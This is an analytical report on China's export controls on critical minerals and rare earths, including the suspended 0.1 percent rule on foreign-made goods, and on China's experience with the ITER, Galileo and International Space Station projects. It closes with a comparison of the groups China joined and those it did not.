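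*China Strengthens Export Controls And Proposes New Licensing Rules* (Guo, 2025) dates the unreliable entity list to the same year. The Chinese government uses the list against foreign companies it accuses of harming China's interests, and the penalties go well beyond export controls. When the Commerce Ministry added 14 foreign entities in October 2025, it barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. It also barred Chinese organisations from doing business with them or sending them data, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

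One of the 14 was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to learn how they were made. In 2023 it showed that SMIC was making an advanced processor for Huawei, and in 2024 it found Taiwanese and South Korean components in a Huawei AI chip. Both findings prompted American investigations, so China was punishing a company that had helped the US government find gaps in its chip controls.

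In 2024 the State Council issued new regulations on dual-use exports. They replaced the separate rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods, according to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An exporter of fermenters and an exporter of gallium now apply for licences under the same rules.

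Article 49 of these regulations lets the Commerce Ministry require people outside China to get a Chinese licence before they supply certain goods to particular countries, organisations or individuals. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) explains that this covers Chinese dual-use goods, foreign-made goods that contain them, and foreign-made goods produced with Chinese technology. For a year the ministry did not make clear how it would use the power.

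### From gallium to rare earths

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre. The government could still approve each sale, but gallium prices rose sharply and buyers rushed to find other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. They had few alternatives because China supplied 99 percent of the world's gallium in 2024. China later required licences for antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants.

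On 3 December 2024 the Commerce Ministry went further and stopped most sales of these metals to the United States. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) notes that Washington had announced new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment the day before. The ministry's notice bans exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under it, officials will also "in principle" refuse licences to send gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamond, to the United States, and will check graphite buyers more strictly.

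The notice's Chinese text also provides for legal action against anyone, in any country, who breaks these rules by passing such Chinese-origin goods to Americans. The notice cites nonproliferation obligations as one of its grounds, but no nonproliferation treaty requires China to keep gallium from the United States.

On 4 April 2025, after President Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths, a group of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. The seven are samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covers their alloys and the magnets made from them, and it applies to buyers in every country.

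This gave Chinese officials power over a very concentrated trade. China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths and makes 94 percent of its permanent magnets, according to BBC reporting relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) puts China's share of refining at more than 91 percent in 2024. Even the Mountain Pass mine in California, which supplied about 15 percent of the world's rare earth oxide in 2020, sent most of its concentrate to China for processing.

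Within weeks of the April announcement, carmakers were short of magnets. Ford had to close the Chicago plant that makes the Explorer, and its chief executive described the company's supply as "hand to mouth".

### Foreign-made goods and the 0.1 percent rule

On 9 October 2025, the first working day after a national holiday, the Commerce Ministry published the TechInsights listing and six export control notices. Four of the notices, issued jointly with the customs agency, extended controls to five more rare earths, the equipment for processing rare earths, superhard materials, and certain lithium batteries and the materials used to make them. A fifth controlled the technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and making magnets, and forbade Chinese citizens to help foreign rare earth projects without a licence.

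The remaining notice, number 61, applied Article 49. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a listed foreign-made product if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the product's value. The full text, in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), lists two groups of products. The first is samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, and "parts, components, and modules" that contain these magnets. The second is sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films.

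Suppose a German firm builds an electric motor worth 10,000 dollars, with magnets that contain dysprosium bought from China. The threshold is 0.1 percent of the motor's value, or 10 dollars. If the Chinese dysprosium is worth at least that much, the firm needs Beijing's permission to ship the motor to a customer in the United States or France. Only the listed metals, alloys and oxides count towards the 10 dollars, and neodymium, the magnet's main rare earth, is not listed.

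The result depends on what the firm ships. If it sold the magnets alone for 200 dollars, the same 10 dollars of dysprosium would be 5 percent of their value, far above the threshold. If another company built the motor into a module worth 50,000 dollars, the share would fall to 0.02 percent, and that company could export the module without a licence. But a separate part of the notice, which has no minimum value, covers listed goods that a foreign factory makes with Chinese rare earth technology. A motor with 9 dollars of dysprosium might therefore still need a licence if its magnets came from such a factory.

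The April rules were more lenient on finished goods. They exempted electronic components and products made by further processing magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. So a motor assembled in China might have left the country without a licence if it counted as an electronic product, while the German one needed permission.

Each seller would also have to declare to the next buyer the percentage of Chinese rare earth content. South Korean trade specialists quoted in Asia Economy's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* expected Chinese officials to check this against the manufacturer's bill of materials, which records who supplied each input and at what price. The officials might also ask for customer details and technical specifications. A licence applicant could have had to tell the Chinese government a good deal about its products and customers.

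Officials would normally refuse exports to foreign military users, to companies on China's export control lists, and to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. They would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, making memory chips with at least 256 layers, or developing AI with potential military uses. Humanitarian shipments needed no licence, but exporters had to notify the ministry by email within ten working days.

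### The American rules China copied

Most of this came from American practice. The American "de minimis" rule covers a foreign-made product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. Geopolitechs matches the main clauses of the Chinese notice to these rules one by one, and finds the notice's chip thresholds almost identical to those in American controls on China. The clause on subsidiaries appeared ten days after the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist.

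The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls China's 0.1 percent threshold notably low. It probably had to be low to have any effect, because the listed rare earths are a tiny part of the cost of most products that need them. A threshold of even a few percent would have exempted almost every motor.

Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, describes the notice as China's first claim of control over foreign-made products. That is true of published rules, but South Korean media had reported months earlier that the Chinese government wrote to Korean manufacturers after the April licences, telling them not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors.

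### What China suspended

Trump responded to the October notices by threatening a 100 percent duty on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. He and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month. On 7 November China suspended the six October notices until 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). China therefore never enforced the 0.1 percent rule, which was due to start on 1 December.

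Two days later China also suspended the clause of the December 2024 notice that restricted gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, until 27 November 2026. It kept the clause on military users, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains.

China has since extended both suspensions by two months. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October notices to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it extended the other suspension to 27 January. The trade truce expires on 10 January, according to the American broadcaster VOA, and the 0.1 percent rule would take effect on 11 January, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*.

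| Chinese measure | Applies to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | All countries | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports for military use | United States | In force since December 2024 |
| Refusal of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | All countries | In force since April 2025 |
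| Six notices of October 2025, including the 0.1 percent rule | All countries | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The evidence that the licence requirements for seven rare earths were still in force comes from a small newsletter, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), but it fits the wording of the suspensions, which never included them. Gallium sales to an American chipmaker also still need a Chinese licence, and the suspension only means that officials no longer refuse it by default.

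### New controls during the truce

China kept adding controls after the truce. In January 2026, during a dispute with Japan, it banned dual-use exports that would serve the Japanese military or strengthen Japan's military capabilities (Wise, *China Announces New Export Controls Targeting Japan*, 2026). It has since listed 80 Japanese entities (Anli Partners, *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan*, 2026). Half of them may not receive any Chinese dual-use goods, and the other half face strict checks on who will use the goods and for what.

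In June China added ten American companies to its control list, two weeks after Washington expanded its list of Chinese military companies. The ten American companies included the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. In July China cut off 14 European entities the day after the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong in a package aimed at Russia.

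In October 2026 the Commerce and Science Ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says exporters would need a licence to send abroad the core technology of very large models, such as their weights or source code. A model would count as very large if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations or it had at least 2 trillion parameters. The same requirement would apply to any model among the world's ten best in certain capabilities. Companies could still publish models openly or sell access to them online, but they would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad. The ministries took comments until 15 November and have required exporters to register such deals in the meantime.

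### Effects on trade and on Washington

The December 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies had to bring the metals in through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). China has tried to close such routes. In December 2025 a Shenzhen court gave a 12-year prison sentence to the leader of a ring that had smuggled 166 tonnes of antimony, according to Mondaq's *China Escalates Strategic Mineral Export Controls To "All-of Society Oversight*. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry began offering rewards to people who report violations. Chinese officials appear to police their minerals more keenly than they once policed missile parts, though a single case does not prove a general change.

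Rare earth shipments have also shifted. In June 2026 China exported 49 percent less by volume to the United States than a year earlier and 43.8 percent less to Japan, but 121.4 percent more to the Netherlands, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). Some of the Dutch cargo may have gone on to other countries, but the published tonnages imply that the Dutch increase was only about a quarter of the combined American and Japanese decline. These figures cover one month and all rare earths and related products, including many that need no licence.

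The controls were a limited success in Washington. The United States reportedly agreed to delay its new rule on subsidiaries in return for the suspension of the October notices. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, says Chinese export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China had other leverage too, and both governments wanted relief from tariffs, so the mineral controls were not the only cause.

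The older chip controls stayed in place. After the Busan summit, Trump said Nvidia still could not sell its latest Blackwell chips to China. In November 2026, days before he met Xi again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced rules to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries. China's threat to withhold minerals seems to have been more useful for postponing a new American measure than for removing an existing one, and it did not prevent the November 2026 rules.

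The controls have also given buyers a reason to find other suppliers. From January 2027 the Pentagon will restrict purchases of more Chinese minerals for weapons, including some processed in third countries, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*. The Pentagon is also putting about 174 million dollars into an Australian gallium plant. Replacing Chinese supplies will be slow and expensive. An industry group says approving new sources can take two years, and non-Chinese yttrium oxide recently cost 60 percent more than the average from all sources. But each new plant would reduce the harm China could do by refusing an export licence.

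### Retaliation or plan

The timing strongly suggests retaliation. China restricted gallium sales to the United States one day after new American chip controls, and published the October notices ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese policy observers saw the notices as a reply to American steps after trade talks in Madrid that September, including new blacklistings of Chinese companies and port fees on Chinese ships. China had already provided for this kind of response in Article 48.

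But officials can hardly have drafted six technical notices, one covering more than 20 kinds of equipment, in ten days that included a national holiday. They had probably already prepared most of the package and added the clause on subsidiaries late. The legal basis was even older. The government published its draft law in 2017, a year before SMIC ordered its lithography machine, and issued Article 49 a year before using it.

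China also had commercial reasons to control some of these technologies. In December 2023 it used its trade law to ban exports of several rare earth processing methods, and according to Geopolitechs the aim was to protect its competitive lead. A researcher at a Chinese trade institute defended the October 2025 technology controls partly by arguing that they would keep China at the top of the value chain. The 2026 proposals include methods of making solar cells, an industry in which China leads. Listing MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply chain, would also help preserve China's position whatever happened to the chip controls.

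The two explanations together fit the evidence better than either does alone. China built the legal system over many years for several purposes, but foreign pressure has largely determined when and against whom it used that system. Chip controls were only part of that pressure, since the April 2025 licences followed tariffs and the measures against Japan and European companies arose from other disputes. Without the chip controls, China would probably still have had the law and some licensing of rare earth technology, but it would have been much less likely to single out the United States for a gallium ban or copy the American rules on foreign-made goods. This is partly guesswork, because the Chinese government does not publish its internal discussions.

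China's exclusion from the supplier regimes seems to have played little part in its decision to impose these controls. China does not complain about the exclusion in its notices, and admission to Wassenaar would not have stopped it from imposing the controls, since the Netherlands and Japan added their own while they were members.

### Pressure without allies

These controls are a counter-measure that China imposes alone, without forming a rival club. A club would need other suppliers willing to withhold the same goods. For refined rare earths and magnets, China has almost no other suppliers to recruit, and it does not need them. The Commerce Ministry can impose a control overnight, suspend it in exchange for an American concession, and restore it when the truce runs out. China would act much more slowly if it had to agree each step with partners, and one of them might object, as Russia has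 in Wassenaar.

Because China acts alone, it also has no partners to share the cost of its rules or defend them. The April licences apply to every country, and the 0.1 percent rule would too. That includes the developing countries that voted for China's resolution against undue restrictions on trade. A manufacturer in Pakistan that puts Chinese magnets into its motors would need the same permission from Beijing as one in Germany.

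## Three joint projects: ITER, Galileo and the International Space Station

China can withhold minerals on its own, but it has sometimes looked for partners to build expensive machines. It is a full member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It was a partner in Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, for a few years, and it never got into the International Space Station. All three are capability-pooling projects, so they help show whether the pattern in the export control cases also holds for groups that build something together.

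### How China joined ITER

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine whose magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. It is designed to produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the power that goes into the gas. The European Commission's *State of progress of the negotiations* (2003) put the cost of construction at about €4.6 billion and of the whole project at €10.3 billion, in 2000 prices.

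ITER was short of money when China applied to join. The United States had left in 1998, and the EU's planners had then assumed that Russia would pay 14 percent of the construction cost, the EU and Japan 33 percent each, and the host the rest. By the end of 2002, Russia's share looked closer to 10 percent, and Japan no longer wanted to match the EU's share.

That November the four parties to the talks (the EU, Japan, Russia and Canada) agreed that a newcomer would have to promise a substantial contribution and accept what they had already settled. It would also have to let them check its technical abilities, give assurances about peaceful use and nonproliferation, and respect the existing partners' intellectual property. Every participant would then have to consent. The supplier regimes admit members in much the same way.

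On 10 January 2003, China's Ministry of Science and Technology asked to join the ITER talks and gave the required undertakings. A technical mission reported favourably on China's abilities, the EU supported the request, and the other participants agreed. Chinese delegates joined the talks in St Petersburg on 18 February, less than six weeks later. They said that China, as the largest developing country, greatly needed alternatives to fossil fuels.

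China had also offered to pay about 10 percent of the budget, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *USA and China join ITER international cooperation* (2003). The Commission estimated 10 percent of construction costs at about €460 million. It concluded that the newcomers' contributions could allow a workable division of costs despite the Russian and Japanese shortfalls.

The United States rejoined ITER at the same meeting where China joined. According to the Commission, China did not need US consent to join, though the United States could later have refused to sign a treaty that included China. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, so admitting it to a fusion energy project could not create a new nuclear-weapon state. That probably made it easier for the participants to agree.

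### What ITER's members pay and share

ITER's seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006. China was the last to ratify it, on 24 September 2007, according to *China ratifies ITER agreement* (2007), a notice from the Dutch research organisation NWO-I. The agreement came into force 30 days later.

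Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, according to standard contract wording in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. Each of the six pays about 9 percent, close to what China had offered. Members provide much of their share in kind, as finished components. The Chinese government pays Chinese factories to make China's parts, so the manufacturing experience and much of the money stay in China.

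The treaty also requires members to share inventions. If a Japanese company found a better way to join superconducting cables while making a part for ITER, China would get a free, irrevocable licence to use the method in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, China could get a licence on terms at least as good as those offered to other buyers.

The rule is weaker for trade secrets that a company already had. If the cable method was one of these and ITER needed it, the ITER Organization could use it free of charge to build and run the machine, but Japan would only have to make its best efforts to sell China a licence or the finished part. China gained a right to what the partners invent together and a much weaker claim on what they already knew, and it owes the other six members the same.

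Members may use what they receive through ITER only for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not require members to break their own export control laws, so the United States could refuse to send China a component that American law restricts. The members' council can also propose ITER technology for international control lists, but only if it agrees unanimously. China can therefore veto the council's proposals to groups such as Wassenaar, to which it does not belong.

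Members must also agree unanimously to admit new members, set the total budget or change cost shares. In return for these vetoes, China accepted firmer obligations than any supplier regime imposes. No member could announce its withdrawal during the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction. China has been free to give notice since October 2017 and has stayed.

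### China's own fusion programme

China had been working on fusion for decades before it joined ITER. Its oldest specialised fusion institute, the Southwestern Institute of Physics, dates from 1965 and has built more than 20 experimental devices, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). The institute's HL-3 tokamak reached an ion temperature of 120 million degrees Celsius in 2025. The institute plans to test it in 2027 with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER is meant to burn.

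Another Chinese tokamak, called BEST, may overtake ITER. Its builders in Hefei hope that by about 2030 they will get more power out of the fusion reaction than they put in, and generate some electricity, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates nuclear fusion engineering, targeting power generation demonstration by 2030* (2026). ITER is not due to begin its full research programme until the mid-2030s. By October 2026 workers had finished more than half of BEST's assembly, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026). Both reports come from Chinese state media, and fusion projects have often missed their deadlines.

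It is hard to tell how much of this progress China owes to ITER. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general and chief scientist, told Xinhua's Korean service (2026) that China began with limited technology and experience and advanced rapidly through heavy spending, international cooperation and training. He had reason to be generous, because he was speaking to a Chinese state agency about a member whose deliveries he depends on. But his account is plausible, since making superconducting cable and magnets for ITER is good practice for making them at home. A consortium led by a Chinese company also holds one of ITER's largest assembly contracts, for installing the tokamak.

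ITER benefits from the Chinese programme in turn. HL-3 has been an ITER "satellite" device since 2023, and more than 80 foreign scientists have taken part in its experiments since it opened to them in 2024. ITER has also agreed to commission BEST jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BEST is smaller than ITER but technically similar, so ITER's staff can try out procedures on it first. The other ITER members can also closely observe a national project that might otherwise have developed out of their sight.

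China has also begun to organise its own fusion cooperation. At an event in Vienna in September 2026, its state fusion company signed a new agreement with ITER and proposed an international programme for joint procurement and common industrial standards. The company justified the proposal by saying that existing international bodies concentrate on research and neglect engineering. At least for now, the proposal adds to ITER rather than competing with it.

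### What Europe offered China in Galileo

The EU planned Galileo as a civilian alternative to the American GPS satellite navigation system, with 30 satellites at a cost of about €3.2 billion. China, the first big outside partner, signed a cooperation agreement with the EU in Beijing on 30 October 2003. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner in charge, said the agreement opened the way to a Chinese stake of some €200 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Loyola de Palacio welcomes the green light for an EU-China agreement*. That would have been about 6 percent of the cost. Some accounts give the pledge as €230 million, but they may have confused the currencies, because Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported it as €200 million and converted this to 230 million dollars.

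The agreement committed Europe to much less than the ITER treaty did. Its text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), lists research, manufacturing, launches, standards and training as fields for cooperation, but does not guarantee China a contract in any of them. It leaves the size of China's payment to a later deal. China might also need permission from Galileo's security authority before exporting sensitive Galileo items to other countries.

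The agreement also left out the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for European police and armed forces that is harder to jam than the civilian one. China could get access only through a separate agreement, and Carstens, a journalist covering the EU, reported that European officials said China would not be given access.

Galileo's managers signed their first three contracts with Chinese firms in July 2005, according to the Taipei Times (2005). One was for a land transport system that would use Galileo's signals, and another was for better navigation and communications on China's fishing boats. The two sides had set aside €70 million of the Chinese money for such applications. The work gave Chinese companies practice in using a navigation signal but taught them little about building the satellites that produce it.

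The United States had no vote on Galileo, but it objected to the project. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, an article written while the partnership was in trouble, describes how the United States first tried to delay Galileo and then complained that its signals would interfere with those of GPS. The EU and the United States settled the interference dispute in June 2004, but by then the United States also saw China's participation as a threat to US security and economic interests.

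Lague (2005) reported in *GPS substitute for China?* that Western defence experts shared the concern, warning that China would score a military victory when its companies began work on Galileo, even if Europe kept its arms embargo. The four Chinese companies overseeing the research were all state-owned. The warning was reasonable, because armed forces use precise positioning to guide missiles. But anyone with a receiver could use Galileo's open signal, so the additional risk from China's participation was what its engineers might learn from the work.

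### How the partnership failed

When the British government published the 2003 agreement in August 2007, it still marked the agreement as "not in force". China later lost its place in the project. Inside GNSS's *Remembrance of Things Past* quotes Gongling Sun, the European representative of China's main satellite builder, as saying "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". Sun did not say who withdrew the invitation or why. The agreement fixed neither China's payment nor its share of the work, so the EU could let the partnership lapse fairly easily, whereas ITER's members could not have dropped China in the same way.

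By 2009 Galileo was behind schedule, and China was making rapid progress on its own system, BeiDou, whose second generation was also known as Compass. China had announced that BeiDou would transmit on the frequency that Europe wanted for Galileo's encrypted signal. If two systems use the same frequency, neither owner can jam the other's signal without jamming its own.

Europe had once planned to place Galileo's encrypted signal over the GPS military signal, but gave up the idea. China was now using the same tactic against Europe, according to SpaceNews. Several European officials suspected that China's real aim was to bargain for access to Galileo's encrypted signal.

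### What BeiDou owed to the exclusion

The dates only partly support the conclusion that Europe created a competitor by shutting China out. China built BeiDou in three stages.

The first stage of BeiDou clearly did not draw on Galileo. Chinese engineers studied this stage in the 1980s and began it in 1994, according to *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*. It started working in 2000 with two satellites and covered only China and its surroundings. It was an "active" system, in which a user's terminal had to transmit a signal to find its position.

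The second stage was a "passive" system like GPS, whose users only receive signals. China began studying it in 1999, four years before the Galileo agreement, and began building it in 2004. China was still a welcome partner in Galileo then, and its firms got their first Galileo contracts a year later. Its exclusion from Galileo therefore cannot explain the second stage either.

China was open about wanting both Beidou and Galileo. The preamble of the 2003 agreement recognised the "advanced state" of China's satellite navigation work, "notably the Beidou programme", and one article provided radio frequencies for both systems. When SpaceNews later pressed a Chinese official about Compass, he said that China's needs were big enough for a national system and a role in Galileo.

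The exclusion might have influenced only the third stage, which extended BeiDou to the whole world. That stage began in 2009, according to CGTN's *BeiDou Satellite System*, and China launched the stage's last satellite on 23 June 2020 (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, *BeiDou*, 2022). A 2016 Chinese white paper, available as CGWIC's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*, presents the three stages as one strategy. But the government wrote it after the first two stages had succeeded, and could easily have made the plan look tidier than it was. The 2003 agreement is weak evidence that China had not yet settled on worldwide coverage, because it defines Galileo as a global system and BeiDou only as "a satellite navigation system".

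China had reasons besides its exclusion from Galileo to build a global satellite navigation system. Galileo's delays had made the project less dependable, and *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* attributes them to a dispute among the companies that were to build it. China's armed forces also needed an encrypted signal that no foreign government could switch off or jam at will. Europe had kept its encrypted signal out of the agreement from the start, so China would have needed its own even if it had remained a partner in everything else. At most, the exclusion removed a reason to stop at a regional system.

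BeiDou may also have benefited from China's contacts with Europe. The Chinese government ordered 18 to 20 rubidium atomic clocks, of the kind navigation satellites rely on, from the Swiss company Temex. *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe*, a press article preserved on an Indian defence forum, argues that BeiDou drew on European know-how more generally. The clocks are weak evidence that China gained technology through Galileo, because it bought them commercially from a firm outside the EU and could probably have done so without joining the project. The order was also too small to equip a system of Galileo's size.

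### The space station and the 2011 law

The International Space Station is a joint project of the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries. In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister of science and technology said China would like to take part. By then China had become the third country to launch astronauts into orbit, after Russia and the United States. But earlier in 2007 it had destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, which alarmed other governments. The United States did not accept the offer.

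*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) is a published debate between Dan Hart, a former space executive, and Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, moderated by Brian Weeden. It describes how the Obama administration wanted to explore cooperation with China in space, and how NASA's head, Charles Bolden, went to China on a fact-finding trip. Frank Wolf, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, objected because of China's human rights record. Bolden recalled Wolf saying he would "make us pay".

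Wolf attached the restriction to a funding bill in April 2011, according to *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki, 2013). The restriction bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting Chinese visitors. An agency can get an exception by certifying to Congress that no sensitive technology will leak, and the FBI must now review that certification.

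NASA soon suspended a joint project with China, begun in 1997, to measure the Earth's shape and gravity, and resumed it only in 2013. The president's science adviser, John Holdren, thought Congress had overstepped its powers and held meetings with the Chinese anyway, at a cost of about $3,500. Congress then cut his office's budget.

The law mostly confirmed an existing refusal to let China join the station, though it is often blamed for keeping China out. China had already waited more than three years without an invitation, and the partners had just finished assembling the station. The law covers only bilateral dealings, so NASA officials can still meet Chinese officials at the United Nations and at conferences. But NASA could hardly have brought a Chinese module or crew aboard without working directly with Chinese agencies. China contributed nothing to the station and received no technology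 from it.

### Whether exclusion produced Tiangong

China now has its own permanently crewed space station, Tiangong. Hart argues that being kept out of the American-led station strengthened China's resolve to build its own. Chang (2024), in *Space Race 2031*, goes further and calls Tiangong "a natural product of the Wolf Amendment".

Cheng replies that the plan was much older. China formally began its human spaceflight programme, Project 921, on 21 September 1992, with a space station as its third part. That was almost two decades before the amendment and 15 years before China expressed interest in the international station. The date comes from the website of the Chinese space agency, which could have made the history look neater than it was. But the first parts of the programme happened as described, since China had an astronaut in orbit by 2003.

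Cheng's reply refutes Chang's claim. It does not fully refute Hart's, because a government can approve a station and then delay it, shrink it or merge it with another, and exclusion might have made those choices less attractive. But Hart gives no evidence that China enlarged its station or brought it forward after 2011. The other two projects also weaken his claim. China kept building BeiDou while it was a partner in Galileo, and it is building BEST while a member of ITER. China would probably have built Tiangong even with a place on the International Space Station.

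Cheng adds that the Chinese military runs much of the country's space programme, including its launch sites. Partnering with China would therefore have meant working with the same forces that were spying on American computer networks. This is a better argument for the refusal than slowing China down, which both men consider futile.

The exclusion did affect which countries work together. China plans to host foreign astronauts on Tiangong, and the partners intend to retire the International Space Station in 2031. If no successor is ready by then, countries that want to send people to a station will have to ask China.

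### Two plans for the Moon

China has come closer to forming a rival club in lunar exploration than in export controls. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for civil exploration of the Moon that accompany Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts there. In 2021 China and Russia agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station, which Hart describes as completely independent of Artemis, with its own partner countries.

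The case for blaming exclusion is stronger for the lunar station than for Tiangong, because the lunar project took shape after the 2011 law had made a partnership with NASA almost impossible. China was also able to recruit Russia, which had helped build the International Space Station and had decades of experience in human spaceflight. By contrast, most of the countries that supported China's complaints about export controls had little to withhold.

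Still, China might have wanted to lead its own project whatever NASA offered. Artemis is an American programme, and by 2021 China had the rockets, landers and money to do without it.

The separation now disadvantages the United States too. When China offered foreign researchers access to its lunar samples, NASA had to certify to Congress, with the FBI's agreement, that letting American scientists study them would not endanger national security. The restriction remains in force. According to guidance from Northwestern University, NASA will not continue funding a project that involves people affiliated with China. In February 2026, two congressional committee chairmen were pressing for stricter compliance.

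### National programmes inside and outside

| | ITER | Galileo | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | All participants in the talks, unanimously | The EU and its member states | The United States, in practice |
| What China gave | About 9 percent of construction, much of it as parts | A pledge of about €200 million | Nothing |
| What China received | Licences for shared inventions, manufacturing experience | Contracts for applications, no encrypted signal | Nothing |
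| When China's own programme began | 1965 | 1994 | 1992 |
| What China has built since | HL-3, with BEST under construction | BeiDou, worldwide since 2020 | Tiangong |

China had a national programme in each field before it approached the foreign project, and it continued that programme whatever answer it received. It joined ITER but did not come to rely on the reactor in France. It kept developing BeiDou both while it was a partial member of Galileo and after it lost that membership. In space, the United States refused all cooperation, and China built the station it had already planned.

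China also had needs in these technologies that no partner could fully meet. For example, it could not rely on a foreign navigation signal in a war, and a share in ITER does not provide a domestic fusion industry. The three cases are weaker evidence about fields where China had no programme of its own, because it might have depended on its partners for much longer.

China's membership made more difference to the other members. In ITER, China contributed about a tenth of the construction budget, supplied difficult parts competently, and gave the other members access to its machines. It also accepted rules on peaceful use and shared inventions. Europe got far less from Galileo, because it gave China a partial role that raised expectations and then pulled back. China went on to build a rival system and claimed for it the frequency Europe wanted for its own encrypted signal.

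## What separates the clubs China joined from those it did not

China continued its own fusion, navigation and space programmes whatever answer it got from foreign partners. Its record with the export control clubs is less uniform. The table compares all eight groups on the six questions set out at the start.

| Group | What it controls or builds | Was China a target? | Price of entry | What entry offered | Who could refuse | What China did next |
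|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee (joined 1997) | Nuclear exports | No | Inspection of items sold, which China already required | A step towards buying American reactors | Any member | Joined the NSG in 2004 |
| NSG (joined 2004) | Nuclear exports, on stricter terms | No | New reactor deals with Pakistan | Status and a veto | Any member | Sold Pakistan more reactors, resisted India's entry |
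| MTCR (put off in 2004) | Missiles and their parts | Yes, at first | Sales to Iran and Pakistan | A veto and shared intelligence | Any member | Kept its copied list, and its firms kept selling parts |
| Australia Group (talks only) | Chemical and biological exports | Mainly others | Reporting refusals, following list changes | A veto and refusal notices | Any member | Adopted most of the list |
| Wassenaar (talks only) | Arms and advanced technology | Partly, in practice | Endorsing a list that others used against its purchases | A veto over that list | Any member | Held no formal talks after 2008 |
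| ITER (joined the talks in 2003) | A fusion reactor | No | About 9 percent of construction | Shared inventions, manufacturing work | Any participant | Kept building its own reactors |
| Galileo (partner from 2003, later dropped) | Satellite navigation | Only for the encrypted signal | A pledge of about €200 million | Contracts for applications | The EU and its members | Made BeiDou global |
| International Space Station (never admitted) | A crewed station | No | Never negotiated | Never negotiated | The United States, in practice | Built Tiangong |

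No single factor separates the groups China joined from those it did not. How much China had to give up comes closest, since it gave up little to join the nuclear groups and got good value for its money in ITER. But joining the Australia Group would also have required little of China, and it never got beyond consultations with that group.

### American pressure and its limits

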